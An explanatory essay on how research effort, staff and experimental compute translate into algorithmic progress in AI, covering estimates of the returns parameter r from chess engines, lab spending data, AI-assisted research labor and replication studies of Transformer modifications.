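The best-known use of this framework is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). It reports that sustaining Moore's law now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues estimated that research productivity for chips fell by an average of 6.8% a year.

The value of r for chips is high, even though better chips became much harder to find. Density grew at a constant 35% a year, so research effort must have grown about as fast as productivity fell, by 6.8% a year. Dividing 35 by 6.8 gives an r of about 5, which means each doubling of research effort went with about five doublings in density.

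For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues found that research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity had fallen 41-fold. They measure research productivity as the economy's productivity growth divided by research effort, so the rise in effort accounts for most of the fall. Slower productivity growth accounts for the rest, a factor of less than 2.

The corresponding r is about 0.32 if λ is 1. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) fitted the model to the same data with a different method and got about 0.25. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 3/4 and β = 2.4 for the economy, which gives 0.31. At these values, a tenfold rise in research effort eventually about doubles productivity. Since r ranges from 0.3 for the whole economy to 5 for chips, figures from other fields are a poor guide to deep learning.

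### A sudden tenfold rise in effort

Suppose that algorithmic efficiency triples every year and that λ and β are both 0.5. Then r is 1, and effort must also triple every year to sustain the pace. Cunningham and colleagues get the same growth rates in a rough calibration that counts compute as part of effort. Now suppose that effort jumps tenfold overnight and then keeps tripling every year.

The growth rate immediately rises by a factor of 10^0.5, or about 3.2. But the field then uses up the easier improvements sooner, and growth slows back towards its normal rate. Erdil and colleagues give an exact solution of the equation, from which we can calculate the lead at any time:

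| Years after the jump | Growth rate, relative to normal | Efficiency, relative to no jump | Lead in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 7.5 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 1.05 | 9.1 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 9.9 | 2.1 |

In the first year, efficiency rises 11-fold instead of threefold. After five years, it is growing only 5% faster than normal, so the jump would be hard to detect from the pace of progress at that point. But efficiency is then nearly ten times what it would have been. At the normal pace of tripling every year, a tenfold gain takes about 2.1 years, so the field stays about 2.1 years ahead permanently.

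Effort growing at its normal rate would also have taken 2.1 years to rise tenfold. The figures match because, on a steady path in this model, a jump in effort brings forward progress that growing effort would have achieved later. If effort normally grew by only 26% a year, a tenfold jump would put the field ten years ahead.

### Ten years without growth in effort

Suppose effort in the same field stayed at its starting level for ten years. With λ and β at 0.5, the square root of A would rise by the same amount every year. If A starts at 1, that amount is half of ln 3, or about 0.55, so the square root of A would reach about 6.5 and efficiency would rise 42-fold. If effort had kept tripling, efficiency would have risen by a factor of 3^10, or about 59,000.

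The slowdown is gradual. Efficiency still rises 2.4-fold in the first year, but only about 1.2-fold in the tenth. With frozen effort, the field needs ten years to make the progress it would make in 3.4 years with growing effort.

The field with frozen effort achieves 5.4 doublings, and the field with growing effort achieves 15.8. If the model holds, growth in effort therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the growing field's doublings, even though that field progresses at a constant pace.

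How much progress a field would have lost without more researchers depends on β as well as on r. If λ and β were both 1, r would still be 1, but ten years of frozen effort would yield only a 12-fold gain. If both were 0.25, the gain would be about 200-fold.

The comparison is also extreme, because a field that triples its effort every year for ten years ends up with 59,000 times as much. Only a few laboratories have grown that fast, and only for a few years. Suppose instead that effort rose tenfold over the ten years, while efficiency still tripled every year and λ was still 0.5. A steady pace then requires a β of about 0.1 and an r of nearly 5. If effort had stayed constant, efficiency would have risen about 1,500-fold instead of 59,000-fold. Growth in effort would therefore account for a third of the doublings instead of two-thirds, which is still a large effect.

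### The estimate from a chess program

The best data on r for software come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Erdil and colleagues used 255 measurements of its playing strength between 2013 and 2024. They converted strength into efficiency by estimating how much extra computing time would have produced the same improvement. By this measure, a gain of about 100 rating points counts as a doubling of efficiency. They measured research effort by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the platform where developers try out proposed changes.

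The estimate of r is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so two standard errors on either side give a range of about 0.5 to 1.1. A tenfold rise in testing would then eventually make Stockfish about 7 times as efficient as it would otherwise be (range about 3 to 13). The separate estimates, 0.39 for λ and 0.48 for β, are close to the values of 0.5 in the worked examples.

Stockfish allows separate estimates because testing and efficiency did not rise together. The amount of testing rose and fell, and efficiency jumped in 2020, when developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions.

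We don't know how well this applies to deep learning. Stockfish is a single program with a narrow purpose, and the number of tests reflects how many experiments were run more than how many people worked on the program. A developer who thinks of a better idea without running more tests adds nothing to this measure of effort.

### Other software, with one growth rate each

Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for four other areas. They measured effort by using the OpenAlex database to count the people who wrote relevant papers. Their only measure of progress in each area was an average growth rate over 4 to 21 years. For image recognition, for example, they used the finding that the compute needed halved every nine months.

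| Area | Measure of effort | Central estimate of r | 90% interval | Long-run gain from ten times the effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | Tests per day | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 | 7× |
| Computer vision | Authors | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 27× (7× to 260×) |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 38× (3× to 4,700×) |
| Logic-problem solvers | Authors | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 3,500× (19× to 8 million×) |
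| Linear programming | Authors | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 12× (2× to 1,200×) |

The last column is 10^r. Small differences in r greatly change the gain from a tenfold rise, so the intervals for the gains are very wide. The figures also describe different kinds of efficiency. For computer vision, efficiency refers to the compute used in training, but for reinforcement learning it refers to how much experience a program needs to learn a task.

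Most of these estimates rest on a single growth rate because studies of software progress usually report only long-run averages. Measuring efficiency at many dates would require comparable records of old programs and how much computation they used, which rarely exist. The equation has three unknown constants, λ, β and θ, so determining them requires at least four measurements of efficiency, even without random noise. An average growth rate amounts to only two, one at the start of the period and one at the end.

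Erdil and colleagues used Bayesian statistics to get an answer anyway. They started with a very broad range of possible values and narrowed it to those that fitted the one growth rate. Their 90% range for r was 0.03 to 37.5 before they used any data, and 0.82 to 2.42 once they used the data for computer vision. But with only one growth rate they could not test whether the model was right, and the result depends partly on the starting assumptions. λ remained almost unknown, with a range of 0.3 to 6.0 for computer vision, so we can learn very little from these estimates about how quickly extra effort pays off.

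Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which summarizes this work, gives the most weight to the chess estimate because the chess data are the best.

### Who counts as research effort

The intervals do not include uncertainty about how to measure research effort, which could matter more than any other source of uncertainty. Erdil and colleagues warn that in a new field, a narrow count of researchers often grows much faster than a broad one because it starts from almost nothing.

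For computer vision, they counted everyone who wrote a paper that OpenAlex assigned to both computer vision and deep learning. Their figures imply that this group grew by about 90% a year. Efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year, and dividing the two growth rates gives an r of 1.45, close to the full estimate. Using a broader group that grew tenfold in ten years would give an r of about 4. A tenfold rise in effort would then raise efficiency about 10,000-fold instead of 27-fold.

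This does not mean that researchers were more useful under the broader count, because dividing growth rates attributes all long-run growth in efficiency to growth in effort. If effort rose tenfold while efficiency rose 10,000-fold, the result is that tenfold effort yields a 10,000-fold gain, whatever caused it.

The method also requires growth to have settled into a steady state. In the example where effort stayed constant for ten years, efficiency rose 42-fold, so dividing one growth rate by the other would give an infinite r, although the true value was 1. Similarly, Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and its testing by 23%, which gives an r of 2.4, nearly three times the value from the full analysis. Deep learning was a young field in 2012, and some of its later progress may also have come from easy improvements that even a constant number of researchers would have found.

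### Forethought's higher estimate

In 2025 Forethought combined these results with other evidence and concluded that AI software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown, which implies an r above 1. For language models, it estimated that efficiency doubles about every six months, midway between two imperfect figures. Training efficiency doubled about every eight months, but that leaves out fine-tuning and other improvements after the main training run. The cost of running a model of a given quality halved in about four months, but that includes the effect of cheaper hardware.

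For algorithms in general, Forethought compared a median efficiency gain of 28% a year with growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. This gives an r of about 4, which Forethought treats with particular caution. Few programmers work on improving algorithms, and the number of degrees is a poor measure of how many graduates go into research.

Forethought's overall best guess for AI software was an r of 1 to 4. This estimate includes two upward adjustments, each by as much as a factor of two. One accounts for improvements that add to better training, such as fine-tuning, and the other for new abilities that efficiency figures miss. Adjusting upward is reasonable in both cases, but the size of each adjustment is a matter of judgment.

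Computing power also grew over the same period, and some of the gains in efficiency may have depended on it. Forethought therefore lowered its guess for r to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where computing power stays fixed. A tenfold rise in effort would then produce a gain of 3-fold to 100-fold, compared with 10-fold to 10,000-fold before the correction. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also warns that existing estimates of r may be too high for this reason.

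Whether this is an error depends on which effect we want to estimate. Deep learning funding after 2012 paid for both people and chips, so the higher range is closer to the effect of funding as a whole. The lower range is closer to what more researchers would have achieved with the same computers.

Epoch AI and Forethought mainly wanted to know whether r is above 1, because they were studying what would happen if AI systems did all AI research. In the model, progress would then keep accelerating if r were above 1, even without more chips. When humans do the research, the gain from extra effort changes only gradually as r passes 1. A tenfold rise in effort produces about a 6-fold gain if r is 0.8 and a 16-fold gain if r is 1.2.

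### Fast growth and parallel work

Economists have checked models of this kind mainly against growth of a few percent a year, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* points out. Research effort in the US economy grew by about 4% a year, while staff at the leading AI laboratories have doubled or tripled in a year. An exponent that describes slow growth well may not describe such rapid growth.

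The model also sets no limit on how many people can usefully work at the same time, so with enough researchers it predicts any amount of progress in any period, however short. In the worked example, a millionfold jump in effort would make growth a thousand times as fast. Efficiency would then triple in less than 12 hours, even though a large training run takes months.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, uses a robot factory to illustrate the problem. Today's engineers couldn't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, however many joined the team. They have to find, install and test possible improvements, usually in several rounds. AI research has similar constraints. Some computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, and researchers need to divide the work and learn from each other's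 results.

Trammell proposes that useful effort is limited by the number of researchers or the means of coordinating them, whichever is scarcer. Better tools can raise the limit. A more accurate simulator of the factory, for example, would let engineers test several changes at once.

This objection is probably more serious for future AI researchers, whose numbers could grow very quickly, than for the growth in human researchers since 2012. Trammell thinks a lack of researchers and other inputs has usually been the tighter constraint. But the objection weakens the example of an overnight tenfold jump. A real field could not absorb ten times as many people at once, so the burst of rapid growth would be smaller and later. The tenfold lead could still appear eventually if the field learned to organize the additional work.

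Other equations would change the answer more. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions one in which the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of the number of researchers and ideas do not get harder to find. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 researchers would then make growth only a third faster, because ln 10,000 is a third larger than ln 1,000. But the increase would be permanent, so after enough years the lead would exceed any that the Jones model allows. Data from a short period may not be enough to distinguish a small permanent increase in the growth rate from a large temporary one.

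### Does research effort have a measurable influence?

The most basic objection is that these estimates mostly assume that effort affects progress, when they are meant to show it. For the four areas with a single growth rate, Erdil and colleagues allowed only positive values of λ, so they could not have found that effort has no influence. Dividing growth rates also gives a positive r whenever effort and efficiency both rise, even if neither affects the other.

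A better test compares the full model with one in which λ is zero. Erdil and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two for the US economy (p = 0.13). The number of researchers and productivity rose almost in parallel, with a correlation of 0.974, so 67 years of data provide only about as much information as three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately. The data are compatible with research effort strongly influencing productivity, but on their own they provide little evidence for it.

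In chess, the test clearly favored the model in which effort matters. If the amount of testing had no influence on Stockfish's progress, a difference this large between the two models would arise by chance only about 0.4% of the time (p = 0.004). Erdil and colleagues then fitted both models to the first 80% of the data and used them to predict the rest. The later data were about 16 times as probable under the model in which effort matters, which they call only a slight advantage. They split the data after the 2020 jump because otherwise the comparison would mostly have shown which model better predicted one unusual event.

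The chess result is uncertain because causation could run the other way. Developers may test more when they see promising ideas, in which case the ideas would cause both the testing and the progress. They may also test more when progress is slow, which would hide some of the true effect. To settle this, Erdil and colleagues needed something that changed the amount of testing but affected progress in no other way. They found no suitable data, and they acknowledge that better controls could overturn the result.

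The same problem is probably worse in deep learning, where successes attract money and people within months, so even a detailed yearly record of algorithmic efficiency would not be enough to measure λ. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate relies on shakier data and assumptions than most people realize, and that experiments are the best way to improve the evidence.

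Trammell suggests giving differently sized groups of AI agents the same well-defined task, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. The experimenter would set the size of each group, so success could not attract more effort. All groups would also start from the same level of efficiency, so early differences would mostly reflect λ rather than β. The result would apply directly only to AI agents, whose ideas may overlap more than those of human researchers.

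## Did people or experimental compute do more of the research?

Many estimates of how research effort affects progress measure effort only by the number of researchers. But the money that paid for more researchers also bought chips for their experiments, so these estimates count the chips' contribution as the researchers'. At OpenAI, extra compute probably accounts for about three-quarters of the growth in research effort after 2022. This figure is uncertain because it comes from one company and assumes that it divided its budget well between people and compute.

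### Where OpenAI's research compute went

By one estimate, about 90% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024 went to work other than final training runs. The estimate is based on press reports about investor documents from September 2024, so the figures for the last months of the year are projections. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, but OpenAI had spread the research costs over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts research spending in 2024 at $2 billion and the total at $5 billion.

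The cost of the final runs is also an estimate. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 chips ran for 90 to 165 days. The margin of error is wide, but even if the final runs cost twice as much as estimated, about 80% of the money would still have gone to other things, and experimental compute was only one of them.

Leading companies may need more experiments than companies that can copy what already works. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern at two smaller Chinese companies and found it only at MiniMax, largely because of one video model.

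### Counting people and compute together

Ho and Whitfill used both staff and compute to estimate how fast research effort grew at OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. They used natural-log growth rates, in which a rate of g means growth by a factor of e^g a year.

| Quantity | Growth rate per year | As a factor |
|---|---|---|
| Compute at OpenAI | 1.3 | 3.7× |
| Staff at OpenAI | 0.85 | 2.3× |
| Algorithmic efficiency of language models | 1.1 | 3.0× |

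To combine people and compute, they weighted each by its share of research spending. They put the share of compute at 0.67, which leaves 0.33 for staff:

growth in research effort = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 0.87 + 0.28 = 1.15.

Compute contributed 0.87 of the 1.15, or about three-quarters. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of effort, as in the Jones model, gives

r = 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96.

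With this r, ten times as many people with ten times as much compute would eventually make algorithms about 9 times as efficient. If the weights stay fixed, ten times the compute alone would make them about 4.4 times as efficient, and ten times the staff alone about 2.1 times. If Ho and Whitfill had counted only staff, r would have been 1.1 / 0.85, or about 1.3. A tenfold rise in staff would then have seemed to produce a 20-fold gain, even though most of that gain depended on the extra compute.

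The weight of 0.67 is the midpoint of two estimates. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, which gives compute a share of 59%. A fuller calculation, which counted only research staff but included their company shares and a broader set of research costs, gave about 75%. The choice of weight hardly affects r, which is 0.99 with the lower weight and 0.93 with the higher one. Compute's part of the growth in effort ranges from 69% to 82%.

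OpenAI's research compute may have grown more slowly than Ho and Whitfill assumed. Epoch AI puts the company's spending on research and development compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. If chips also became 40% more cost-effective, its research compute grew about 2.5-fold from 2024 to 2025. At that rate, compute would account for 69% of the growth in effort, and r would be about 1.2.

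### Research outside the company

Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that their data on OpenAI's staff and compute leave out research at other institutions, even though OpenAI could use the results. The Transformer, for example, relies on residual connections, which carry information past a layer of the network and owe much to work in computer vision. Staff and compute probably grew more slowly at universities than at AI companies, so including universities would lower the measured growth of research effort and raise r. The size of this effect is hard to estimate because there is little data on academic compute. Methods from universities may also be less useful to companies if the methods fail in the largest models.

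Counting papers includes outside research but leaves out compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists Ho and Whitfill's estimate of r from language model papers as 1.89, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21, about twice their estimate from OpenAI's staff and compute. At the higher estimate, a tenfold rise in effort would yield a 78-fold gain, compared with a 9-fold gain at the lower one.

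The data on efficiency are weak too, since Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate.

Cunningham and colleagues made a simpler calculation in September 2026, assuming that efficiency, staff and experimental compute all tripled each year. They did not know how laboratories divide their spending, but when staff and compute grow equally fast, their weights do not affect the growth of research effort, so r is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. However, threefold growth in staff is at the top of the range they cite. If staff only doubled each year and compute had a weight of 0.67, r would be about 1.14.

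The growth rate assumed for efficiency matters more. Cunningham and colleagues took theirs from a 2024 study of language models. One Epoch AI researcher's best guess for recent models is that efficiency grew tenfold a year. At that rate, r would be 2.1.

Tadepalli divided an efficiency growth rate of 0.92 by a staff growth rate of 0.86 to get an r of 1.07. The aim was to find out how much research AI systems could do on a fixed number of chips, so the calculation leaves out experimental compute and mainly measures how efficiently trained models run. Replacing the staff growth rate with Ho and Whitfill's figure of 1.15 for the growth of research effort would lower r to 0.8.

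| Estimate | What counts as research effort | r |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Papers on language models | 1.89 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Staff and compute at OpenAI | 0.96 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Staff and compute at leading laboratories | 1 |
| Tadepalli | Staff at leading laboratories | 1.07 |

The last three estimates are close together but not independent. Tadepalli's rate for staff comes partly from Ho and Whitfill, and all three depend on similar data about a few companies.

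### Do spending shares measure contributions?

The weights in these calculations come from a standard economic argument, which Cunningham and colleagues derive in general form. Suppose a laboratory spends $67 million on experimental compute and $33 million on researchers. If another dollar of compute helped more than another dollar of salary, the laboratory could move money from salaries to compute and speed up its research without spending more. Once it has made all such changes, the last dollar spent on each is equally useful. One percent more compute costs $670,000 and one percent more staff costs $330,000, so the extra compute contributes about twice as much.

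A laboratory may misjudge what helps its research. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the shares would then reflect the company's beliefs about the value of people and compute, which are informative but may be wrong.

If chips are scarce, a company may also get far fewer than it would like at the current price, and compute's share of spending will understate its contribution. The same can happen with researchers when few people have the right skills. A company may also hire quickly now to have an experienced team in two years, so its spending on staff overstates what they contribute this year.

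Even if the shares are right, they apply only to small changes. Splitting a tenfold gain into 4.4 for compute and 2.1 for people is valid only if the shares stay the same however much the mix changes, which depends on how easily people and compute can replace each other.

### Can people and compute replace each other?

Researchers with little compute can design their experiments more carefully and run only the most promising ones. But eventually someone has to test an idea on a large model, and adding people does not much reduce the compute that test needs. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure which effect is stronger.

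They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company uses σ percent more compute per researcher. When σ is above 1, people and compute are substitutes, and spending shifts towards whichever becomes cheaper. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and spending shifts towards whichever becomes more expensive. At exactly 1, the share of spending on each stays constant. At 0, a company needs people and compute in fixed proportions, and extra people achieve nothing without extra compute.

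The data are 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies used so much more of it per person that its share of spending rose. This suggests that people and compute are substitutes, with an estimated elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58.

However, larger models may require larger experiments. In a second version of the model, Whitfill and Wu measured research compute by how many experiments near the size of the best current models it could pay for. If a company's research compute and its training runs both grow fourfold, this number stays the same. Models grew faster than compute became cheaper, so these experiments became more expensive relative to researchers, yet the experiments' share of spending rose. This suggests that researchers and experiments are complements, and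 the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0.

| Sample or method | σ, counting operations | σ, counting large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
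| Adjusted using local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of these checks as similar to the main results. But calculating compute prices a different way lowers the first estimate to 0.89, which would make people and compute slight complements. So the first version does not consistently indicate that they are substitutes either.

The data on research compute are the weakest part of the study. Companies rarely publish these figures, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. If the true ratio was higher but constant, σ would not change, because the method relies on changes over time. If the ratio itself changed, both estimates could be wrong. The second estimate would be especially affected, because assuming a constant ratio keeps the number of large experiments the same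 throughout the data. The headcounts also include people who do no research, and many of the wages are guesses based on sources such as job postings.

It is not clear which version to prefer. The first has better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed σ, and it changed σ substantially.

The choice of how to count experimental compute could reverse the answer about whether people or compute contributed more. By Ho and Whitfill's figures, OpenAI's compute grew 3.7-fold a year, while the compute used in the field's largest training runs grew about fivefold. If only experiments near full size counted, OpenAI could have run fewer each year than the year before, and all the growth in its research effort would have come from people. That assumption is extreme, since researchers learn a lot from small experiments. But some methods that work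 in small runs fail in large ones, so counting every operation equally probably overstates what the extra compute contributed.

### Researchers with a tenth of the compute

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that researchers who improve AI models would work about 2.5 times slower with a tenth of the compute, once they had adapted. This estimate, based on guesses and some poll questions, gives compute a weight of log10(2.5), or about 0.4, and leaves 0.6 for people.

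With these weights and Ho and Whitfill's growth rates, people and compute would each account for about half of the growth in research effort. Greenblatt's own estimates, fourfold annual growth in compute and 1.6-fold in labor, would raise compute's share to about two-thirds. The labor estimate allows for less capable new hires and the difficulty of dividing work among more people.

Ho and Whitfill's weight of 0.67 implies a larger slowdown than Greenblatt expected. If compute is K and labor is L, both set to 1 at their current levels, the standard formula is

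research effort = (0.67 × K^ρ + 0.33 × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

Setting K to 0.1 and leaving L at 1 gives the following results:

| σ | Slowdown with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|
| 2.58 (substitutes) | 3.2× |
| 1 (constant spending shares) | 4.7× |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 10× |

Greenblatt's figure of 2.5 is closest to the case in which people and compute are substitutes. But it is weak evidence because it relies on guesses about a much larger cut than most researchers at leading laboratories have probably experienced.

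### AI systems as research labor

Headcount is becoming a poor measure even of research labor, because AI systems now do part of the work. Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI contributed no labor before 2025, which they considered safe up to 2023 and borderline for 2024. The problem therefore greatly affects estimates for the most recent years but hardly any of the others since 2012.

OpenAI's product announcement *GPT‑5.6* (July 2026) reports that the share of research compute used to run models that write code for OpenAI's own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. Over the same period, the amount of text that AI agents processed inside the company rose about 22-fold. OpenAI doesn't give the starting share, but since a share can't exceed 100%, it must have been 1% or less, and the current share may still be small. The company also cautions that these figures do not by themselves measure research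 progress.

Anthropic's model Claude writes more than 80% of the code that the company adds to its codebase, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Research has probably not sped up eightfold, since code can be longer than necessary and researchers still have to wait for experiments to finish.

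Estimates of productivity are lower. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's staff reported about 4 times, but Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate. They also cite a comparison of decisions about AI research, in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

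Ignoring the work done by AI tools makes each researcher's contribution look larger than it is. If AI tools made everyone 1.5 times as productive within a year while staff grew 2.3-fold, research labor would grow about 3.5-fold, and Ho and Whitfill's r would fall from 0.96 to 0.86. With labor as the only input, the correct r would be about 0.9, but measuring labor by headcount would give 1.3.

Cunningham and colleagues treat the compute used to run AI systems that do research as a third input, alongside people and experimental compute. In principle, its share of spending would determine how much weight to give it, but they found no data on that share. They think it is probably still low, although they take OpenAI's figures to suggest that research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year. Spending also doesn't reflect improvements in quality, because a better model can do more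 research with the same compute.

A laboratory can now add research labor by buying chips to run AI systems instead of hiring people, so compute can replace researchers more directly than it could in the years that Whitfill and Wu studied. But these systems also need experiments, so if people and experimental compute are strong complements, a shortage of chips for experiments would hold back AI systems too.

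## Why might each added researcher contribute less than the ones before?

Added researchers may contribute less than earlier ones because they duplicate each other's work, compete for the same readers and crowd into the same topics. When researchers re-tested published improvements in deep learning, most were small or disappeared. There is less evidence that this problem got worse as the field grew. A larger field also produced shared software, datasets and benchmarks that helped everyone work faster.

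### Researchers with the same ideas

A simple model shows how strong the duplication effect can be. Suppose that 100 good ideas are within reach and that each researcher finds one of them at random (the numbers are invented). N researchers can then expect to find

100 × (1 − 0.99^N)

different ideas. Fifty researchers find about 40, and 500 find about 99. Ten times as many people produce only 2.5 times as many ideas, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.4 in the Jones model. If 5,000 ideas were within reach, the same tenfold increase would produce 9.6 times as many. The loss therefore depends on how many promising directions a field has for its size.

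Duplicated work is hard to count because a team that is beaten to a result may never publish its own work. Several studies have measured a related loss, in which published improvements fail to hold up.

### Re-testing published improvements

Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, for uses such as image search. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) re-tested 14 methods from 2006 to 2019, using the same base network and the same procedure for choosing settings, and averaging ten training runs for each method. Old and new methods performed similarly under these equal conditions, although many papers had claimed to more than double the accuracy of the 2006 contrastive method. On bird photographs, the contrastive method's first choice was correct 68.1% of the time, slightly more often than any newer method's. On car photographs,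 the best newer method reached 85.5%, compared with 81.8% for the contrastive method.

Part of the claimed progress came from unfair comparisons. One widely cited paper used a stronger base network for its own method than competing methods had used. Most papers tuned their settings on the test images, and most copied poor scores for the old methods from earlier papers instead of running those methods properly.

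In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Fedus and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test on language models. They rebuilt dozens of proposed changes to the Transformer in one codebase and compared them with a standard model of 223 million adjustable weights. Of the 51 versions they reported, 15 finished pretraining with a lower loss than the standard model, a few by margins small enough to be chance. Most of the useful changes were minor, made the model larger or slower, or came from the codebase the team used.

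Five of the 15 successful changes were variants of one idea, a "gated" response function, and a given layer can use only one of them. Counting them separately therefore overstates how much the 15 changes would achieve together.

Narang and colleagues checked whether coding errors or badly chosen settings could explain the poor results. They asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the code, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct. They also tried 25 other configurations of one design, the Universal Transformer. The best one lowered the loss from 2.40 to 2.27, still worse than the standard model's 2.18.

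Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, tested 19 mostly newer changes in models with 1.2 billion weights, using the average score on 12 language and knowledge tests. They trained the standard model three times to see how much its score varied by chance. Six changes seemed to help, six seemed to hurt and seven made no clear difference. With 19 comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 62% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95^19), so the team also applied a stricter test. Only two of the improvements passed it, and the model with one of them failed to train at 3 billion weights. The other change raised the average score from 48.3% to 49.2%.

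The strict test probably rejected some real improvements. All seven promising changes that completed training at the larger size beat the standard model, by 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points. An unlucky run of the standard model could have made them all look good, but even the smallest gain was more than four times the typical variation between runs at the smaller size. Other changes may help only with different settings or in much larger models. One change failed here, although its inventors had reported gains in a model with 671 billion weights.

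These studies suggest that the typical published improvement is worth little, but not that improvements became less reliable as the field grew. Zhao and colleagues count about 5 of more than 40 changes in the 2021 study as meaningful gains, a rate close to the 2 of 19 that passed their own strict test. If the success rate stays the same, twice as many proposals still produce twice as many useful changes. The later test was also harder to pass, because its standard model already included a gated response function and another change that had done well in 2021. But neither study used a random sample of changes, and their tests differed, so they could have missed a moderate fall in the success rate.

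A field can also progress quickly even if most of its papers achieve nothing. Two changes account for most of the measured efficiency gain in language models, so extra researchers may matter mainly because they raise the chance of finding the next large improvement.

### Attention in large fields

A good idea speeds up a field only if other researchers notice it. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argue that new ideas are harder to notice as the number of papers grows. Busy readers and reviewers judge new work by its relation to famous papers, and many new ideas compete for attention at once, so none spreads far. They tested this on 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects, including AI.

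A paper counted as disruptive if later papers tended to cite it without also citing the earlier work it built on. The last row of the table shows the share of highly disruptive papers multiplied by the size of the field.

| | 1,000 papers a year | 10,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of papers that are disruptive | 49% | 27% | 13% |
| Share that are highly disruptive (top 5% of all papers) | 8.8% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
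| Number that are highly disruptive | 88 | 360 | 600 |

Citations also became more concentrated as electrical engineering grew. The most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published 10,000 papers a year and 16.7% when it published 100,000. The share of the less-cited half fell from 43.7% to just over 20%. The list of the 50 most-cited papers changed less from year to year in large fields. The rank correlation between successive years was 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in fields with 100,000.

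Chu and Evans warn that a field's growth may slow its fundamental progress. Their figures fit steeply diminishing returns better than an outright slowdown, because larger fields still produce more highly disruptive papers. When a field grows from 10,000 to 100,000 papers, the number of highly disruptive ones rises by a factor of about 1.7.

Growing fields also get older, and an older field may have settled on a good set of core ideas. Chu and Evans, in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, therefore controlled for the year and for fixed differences between subjects. With these controls, a tenfold rise in papers raised the rank correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of aging. That is a little over a third of the roughly 0.25 rise implied by the uncorrected figures. They acknowledge that they can't rule out that a fruitful set of core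 ideas came first and made the field grow.

The effect may be weaker in deep learning. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), a blog post on the study, finds the study's conclusion plausible for new theories but names deep learning as an exception, because individuals and small laboratories can check such advances fairly easily. AlexNet supports this view, since nearly all entrants to the ImageNet contest had switched to deep learning within two years. But AlexNet's lead was enormous, and a small but real improvement may still go unnoticed. *Position* (2026), an essay on machine learning research, points out that random variation between training runs can exceed the gains that papers report.

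### Crowding into the same topics

Duplication gets worse if new researchers join existing topics instead of starting new ones. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, looked for this pattern in the AI papers posted on arXiv up to August 2020. They used an algorithm to group words that tended to occur together in the papers' abstracts, which gave 557 usable topics. They then calculated how evenly the papers were spread over these topics and how different the topics were from each other.

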